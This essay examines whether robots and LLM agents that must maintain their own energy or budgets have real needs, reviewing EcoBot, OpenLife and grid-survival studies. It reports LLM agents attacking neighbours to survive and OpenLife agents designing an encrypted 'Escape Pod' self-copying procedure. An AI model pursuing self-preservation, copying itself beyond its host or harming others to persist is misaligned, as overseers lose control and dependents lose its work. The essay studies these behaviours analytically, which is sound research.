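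In a thesis on such robots, Wawerla explains the rule that McFarland and Spier gave theirs. For each need, the robot multiplies its deficit by a cue, which is how strongly it senses a way to meet that need. It then pursues the need with the higher product. If its energy deficit is 0.8 and its work deficit is 0.3, and it senses a distant charger at 0.2 and a nearby job at 0.9, recharging scores 0.16 and work scores 0.27, so it works. But if it can't see a charger, recharging scores zero however flat the battery is. Spier solved this by adding a small "ambient" cue that never falls to zero and reflects the robot's expectation that there is a charger somewhere.

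In Brussels, Luc Steels and McFarland made the robots' energy supply depend on their work. The arena contained a charging station and several boxes with lamps inside, which all drew on the same limited power supply. In the magazine Cabinet, Steels recalls that a robot could push a box to put out its lamp for a while, and that the robots couldn't recharge unless they put out lamps this way. Steels also arranged the arena so that one robot could not survive alone.

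These robots needed very little understanding to contribute to their own upkeep. According to Wawerla, they had six behaviours, such as heading for the charger's blue light, each produced by simple rules that adjusted wheel speed. A robot pushed boxes because its designers had made it drive towards the boxes' lamps, and it did not need to know that pushing the boxes freed up power.

In a later simulated version, the robot had to learn when to use each behaviour. It briefly tried a link between a sensor and a behaviour, and kept the link if its battery level stayed higher than before. The standard of success was therefore the robot's own condition, though Steels had chosen that standard. Another roboticist, Birk, objected that such learning is too slow for a robot about to run out of power.

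A robot needs energy to keep working, but whether it should recharge depends on what its owner wants. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, worked out when a robot should recharge if work is worth less the later it is done. For example, a robot's first shift might be worth 100, and it could do another 20 worth of work with the energy it needs to get back to the charger. Using that energy for work would bring the total to 120, but the robot would then stop for good. If each later shift is worth half the one before, recharging every time is better, because the total is 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, which adds up to 200. If each shift is worth only a tenth of the one before, the total from recharging is about 111, so the robot should work until it runs out of energy. Wawerla and Vaughan suggest this might make sense in rescue missions.

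### Robots that digest their food

Researchers in Bristol built robots that got their energy from food. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes one of them, EcoBot-II, which ran on microbial fuel cells containing bacteria that digest food and produce electricity. It ran for 12 days on insects alone while moving towards light, measuring the temperature and sending a radio report about every 14 minutes.

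Its successor, EcoBot-III, also collected its own food and water and expelled its waste. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) reported in *EcoBot-III* that it ran for seven days before a mechanical failure required human help. Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) noted that it moved very slowly and captured only about 1% of the energy in its food.

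EcoBot-III shows that a machine can have a real need for food and still do very little. It comes closer than most machines to Jonas's picture of an organism that lives by exchanging matter with its surroundings, but its bacteria do the metabolising, and the robot doesn't use the food to replace its own worn parts.

### Six agents with bills to pay

LLMs have the opposite combination, with a great deal of functional understanding but no upkeep to earn. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give them some. They gave six LLM agents internet access, long-term memory, messaging accounts, tools and ways to take payments, but no assigned task. Two agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on a smaller Gemma model. The researchers charged every model call to a budget and treated an empty budget as death. Their account covers about twelve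 weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

At first, the system woke an agent every five minutes, dozens of times a night. Each waking cost a few cents, so most of the agent's daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it. The model has no memory between sessions, so each agent keeps files about itself that it reads on waking. After the change, one agent named itself sami and rewrote its file as a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

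The agents began with 600 dollars, and none earned enough to keep going once that ran out, so from 9 May the researchers provided an allowance of 15 dollars a day. One agent, Sami, collected twenty of its essays into a book. A stranger bought it on day 85 for five dollars, a third of one day's allowance, and Sami noticed the sale about a day later.

Other attempts to earn money went worse. Mass posting attracted little interest, and websites blocked several ways of getting paid. One agent, liv, received an access key in an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. After such mistakes, the agents began recording how far they trusted each contact, and one agent warned the others after exposing a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs. Meanwhile, uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, although this was not an obvious way to earn money.

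Masumori and colleagues attribute the failure partly to websites that require phone numbers and try to block bots, and partly to the agents themselves. They found that an LLM that competently solves a problem it is given is much weaker at finding, on its own, the problems it could solve to keep itself running.

If that is right, it's a real limitation that tests with set questions would miss. But it is hard to tell from this study whether the agents were bad at choosing goals or just bad at making money. To find out, researchers could tell a second group of the same agents to earn $15 a day. If these agents failed too, choosing goals would not be the main problem. Ma and Narayanan's imaginary online business had both such an instruction and free computing, while OpenLife had neither.

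Failing to earn a living is also weak evidence of poor understanding, since many people who write good essays can't live on them. The Brussels robots understood far less than these agents, but Steels had built them a world in which a simple behaviour was enough to keep them running.

The study provides even less evidence about how the budget affected the agents. In late April the researchers removed a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation, and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents then sent many more messages when no one had just written to them. Masumori and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of this description from behaviour that arose by itself. People also opened accounts for the agents, repaired faults and added new parts to the system while it ran, often at the agents' request. The agents could find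 out what the project was about, and the study had no comparison group without a budget.

The description may have mattered more than the threat. After the allowance began, the agents sent fewer messages in total, but the share that nobody had prompted stayed high. If the need to earn had been driving the unprompted messages, their share would probably have fallen once the agents no longer had to earn. This evidence isn't strong, because other parts of the system were changing too.

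### Hunger on a grid

Two members of the OpenLife team, Masumori and Ikegami, had already run a simpler and better controlled experiment, reported in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). They put LLM agents on a simulated 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and gains 50 by landing on food. The researchers tell each agent in the prompt that it will die if its energy runs out, and that it can share energy with its neighbours or kill them and take theirs, but they don't tell it to survive.

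The prompt didn't tell the agents to reproduce either, but when food was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced until their numbers were growing exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami see this as a sign of an intrinsic drive. But the prompt listed reproduction among the few things an agent could do, and an agent with spare energy had little else to use it for.

In a harsher test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. One agent warned its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The researchers repeated the test with one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told agents to fetch treasure, either by a safe route or across a poison zone that would kill them. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model showed each behavior.

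| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared energy | Went for treasure, safe route | Went for treasure, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
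| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have survival instincts. A single instinct should show up in both tests, but only GPT-4o fits that pattern well. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed to stay alive in half its trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave its energy away but avoided the poison.

Agents may have avoided the poison to complete the task rather than to survive. The prompt warned them that they would "die soon" after stepping on it, so an agent might reasonably have expected to die before reaching the treasure. The models that always obeyed got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, which suggests that many died on the way.

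There were also probably only six trials of each kind, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of the six normal trials and in one of the six where it was told it was in a game. Even if the extra sentence made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

### Feeding a partner

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used small networks that had not been trained on text, and rewarded them for keeping their energy near a setpoint. In the simplest version, based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, one agent has food and its partner can't reach any. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a one-in-ten chance of dropping at each step. The agent with the food can eat it, which makes its own energy high, or give it to its partner, which makes the partner's energy high.

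An agent that could see its partner starving still kept the food, unless the researchers added half of its partner's drive to its own:

*D* = *D*(self) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

The selfish agent ended its own run by letting its partner starve, because the episode ended for both agents if either stayed low for ten steps. The reward formula seems to explain this behaviour. An agent earns reward by reducing its drive, so one that is already well fed gains nothing by carrying on. Regulating an internal state therefore doesn't automatically give an agent a reason to keep existing, and designers who want such a reason have to add it.

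In another experiment, the agent could observe its partner's energy only through an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network produced from the partner's internal state. Both agents had the same network, so the agent could learn how its own expressions related to its own energy and then read its partner's expressions the same way. On a small grid where the agent had to carry food to its partner, pairs lasted about 2,800 steps on average when the agent had learned to read expressions and shared its partner's distress. They lasted about 1,200 steps when it shared the distress but had not learned to read expressions properly, and about 340 when it could read them but didn't share the distress.

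In this rare case, an agent's own bodily states teach it what a sign means. But it worked because the researchers gave both agents identical bodies. A program with no energy to maintain could also learn the same thing from a table of states and expressions. The shared distress gave the agent a reason to use what it had learned.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, got a similar result with a different kind of agent. In a one-step version of the food problem, the agent switched from eating to passing only when the coupling strength reached about 0.91. When staying alive took more energy, coupled agents didn't always save their partners. Sanyal does not claim that the agents feel empathy.

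### An agent that asks for protection

Chen and Chen made an agent's survival depend on what it says. Their simulated agent starts with 350 units of health and can never regain any. In each encounter a partner makes a request, phrased either politely or in a businesslike way, and the agent responds in one of four ways:

- It stays silent, which costs nothing.
- It refuses but appeals for protection, at a cost of 0.25.
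- It answers and appeals for protection, at a cost of 1.75.
- It answers and offers this as part of an exchange for protection, also at a cost of 1.75.

The environment then does four units of damage to the agent unless its partner chooses to protect it. The model multiplies all damage by 1 + (1 − health/350), so a hit does nearly twice as much harm to an agent close to death as to a healthy one.

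A healthy agent therefore loses about 4 units by staying silent. If it answers, it loses 1.75 units when the partner protects it and 5.75 when the partner does not, so answering is better if the chance of protection is above about 44%. The agent has to learn this chance from experience, by counting how often each response has won protection after similarly worded requests and taking particular account of its current partner. It then estimates how long it would survive after each response if it received no further protection, and usually picks the response with the highest estimate.

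In one population, partners mostly rewarded appeals after a polite request, and offers of exchange after a businesslike one. In another, the pattern was reversed. After 60 encounters, the agents had learned the pattern in their own population and applied it to new requests from strangers. Agents that used this knowledge lived about 1.4 to 1.6 encounters longer than versions that ignored the request's wording and the partner, a gain of 5 to 6%.

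Chen and Chen then took 200 experienced agents from each of two runs and continued each agent under three conditions. In the first, damage lasted and could kill the agent. In the second, the agent suffered damage but the researchers restored its health after every encounter. In the third, it suffered no damage. Agents in the first condition tried to prolong their lives, whereas those in the other two tried to earn an external score for gaining protection efficiently.

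Even when damage didn't last, the agents still had information about which expressions worked. In all three conditions, using the expression that suited the partner raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points. When the researchers restored health after each encounter, the right expression still added about 0.3 encounters to the agent's expected life, but this gain disappeared by the next encounter. When damage lasted, the gains accumulated, and over 40 encounters, agents that used their information about wording and partners survived about 1.0 to 1.3 encounters longer than agents that ignored it.

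Chen and Chen conclude that precariousness contributes separately, by connecting what an agent says now to what it can do later. That is true of their agent, but much of it follows from the design, because no gain in health can carry over if researchers restore an agent's health after every encounter.

The comparison also can't show whether danger helps an agent learn what expressions do, because every agent had done most of its learning while it could die. Danger probably wouldn't help if the encounters were the same, because the learning rule counts the partners' responses and doesn't factor in health. Health affects which responses the agent tries, and so what evidence it collects, but not what it concludes from that evidence.

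### Whose need is it?

Chen and Chen say their agent has "synthetic linguistic agency", as they define it, because it has a body, takes part in linguistic exchanges and can lose its life through them. They say the same of the agents studied by Yoshida and Man and by Masumori and Ikegami. They accept that a system would meet a stronger standard if it produced itself and its needs came from its own organisation. Enactivists would insist on something like that standard, because researchers wrote the rules that determine whether all these agents live or die.

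Computing costs money, so somebody has to pay for OpenLife's agents. But the OpenLife researchers wrote the rule that an agent stops when its account is empty, and they provided an allowance when the agents couldn't survive under it. The rule is more like forbidding Froese and Ziemke's robot to cross the middle of its table than like the real expense of computing.

A defender of OpenLife could answer that an allowance meets a need without removing it, as when parents feed a child. Human wages are a convention too. But parents can't remove a child's need for food, while the researchers could have deleted the rule and the agents would have kept running with empty accounts for as long as someone paid for the computers. Nothing inside an OpenLife agent decays when its money runs out, and its files would still be there a year later.

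Whether anyone can cancel a need seems to matter more than who created it, since people didn't choose their own needs either. By that standard, EcoBot-III has a more genuine need than sami, even though sami can write an essay about needs and EcoBot-III can barely move. EcoBot-III will stop if its bacteria get no food, and editing a file can't change that. It still falls short of the enactivists' standard, because people built its body and have to repair it.

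### Whether a simulated death is a death

When an agent dies on Masumori and Ikegami's grid, the program removes it and its memory, which covers only its last three steps. The language model behind it continues to serve other users. When one GPT-4o agent attacks another, the same model generates both agents' moves.

Chen and Chen's agent has a longer history to lose, and its death is final within the simulation. But their method depends on saving and copying agents. In one experiment they ran seven copies of each experienced agent, each under a different policy, until they died. They acknowledge that their agent is mortal only in a functional sense, and that a machine whose sensors, motors and circuits could really be destroyed would be a stronger case.

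Backups may not matter for explaining the agent's behaviour. It picks its responses by estimating its remaining life, and the estimate ignores backups, just as someone who thinks an unloaded gun is loaded will act as if in danger. But backups matter a great deal to whether anything was at stake. OpenLife's agents did take them into account, designing an "Escape Pod" procedure in which the others would first agree that an agent's host machine had failed, and an encrypted copy of the agent could then move elsewhere. Such an agent has less to lose than an animal, because it need not end when one machine fails.

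### Survival talk and its sources

Masumori and Ikegami think their agents' behaviour comes from human writing. People often write about getting food, avoiding danger and protecting their families, and a model that learns to predict such text learns how people in those situations reason. If so, an agent that writes that it must attack to survive may be continuing a familiar kind of story. The prompt encourages this, since it contains references to death and killing and an instruction to describe the agent's "thoughts and feelings".

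To check whether the word "kill" caused the behaviour, the researchers replaced it with "eliminate" or just "attack", and the agents behaved similarly. But the agents still read that they would die. A stronger check would keep the rules and remove the story, by describing pieces on a board that lose counters and come off at zero. GPT-4o's attacks would be due to reasoning about the rules if it still took its neighbour's counters just as often, and to the story if it stopped.

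GPT-4o's response to the sentence about a game is hard to interpret for the same reason. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that it attacked less because it no longer took the danger seriously, so its earlier attacks may have come from a genuine survival instinct. People do behave differently when they think something is only a game. But only the description of the agent's situation had changed, and a new description would not make a hungry animal less hungry.

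The agents built by Yoshida and Man and by Chen and Chen can't have copied a will to live from human stories. Their designers programmed in what they try to maintain. In all these studies, the agents' self-preserving behaviour came from human text, a prompt or a programmer, and enactivists can fairly say that none of the agents had a need that arose from its own activity. But if an agent abandons a job to save itself, the source of that behaviour makes little difference to someone who depends on the agent to finish the job.

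### Testing whether upkeep improves understanding

None of these studies tested whether having to support themselves improved the agents' understanding. Masumori and colleagues measured how often their agents acted unprompted, how distinct their writing became and how well their memory system answered questions. Masumori and Ikegami counted attacks and gifts, and Yoshida and Man measured how long pairs survived. Chen and Chen came closest, since their agents learned what different expressions would do, but every agent learned this while in danger.

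An experiment could directly test whether having to maintain its own energy supply affects what an agent understands. Researchers could put copies of one agent into a simulated world of unfamiliar substances with invented names. Some would supply energy, others would cause damage, and a few would become harmful only when mixed or heated. Agents in the first group would use energy for every action, and any that ran out would stop permanently and have their memory erased. A second group would get the same results as points, and the researchers would restore any agent whose score reached zero. A third group would only read the first group's records. Half the agents in each group would read a prompt that mentioned death and half would read a neutral one, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the word from the effect of the danger.

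Afterwards, all the agents would take a test in which they had nothing to gain or lose. They would predict what new mixtures do, judge whether sentences containing the invented words were true, and say which substances would harm a creature whose body worked differently from theirs. The last task matters because an agent might learn what is bad for itself without learning what people mean when they call something "poisonous" to somebody else.

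The researchers would have to save each agent's memory for the test before erasing it, and include the agents that died. Agents that learn badly would tend to die first, so testing only the survivors would make danger seem to improve learning even if it didn't. Danger might also make agents learn less, because an agent that could die from a mistake will leave strange substances alone.

To allow for that, the researchers could run the experiment twice, first letting the agents choose what to try, then giving every group the same substances in the same order. If the endangered agents did better only when they could choose, danger would have helped by directing their attention, and a reward for curiosity might do the same. It would be more surprising if they did better after identical experiences. An agent with a learning rule like Chen and Chen's couldn't do that, because its health doesn't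 affect what it learns from an encounter. Researchers would have to build an agent whose condition changes how it learns, such as one that remembers more from encounters that nearly killed it.
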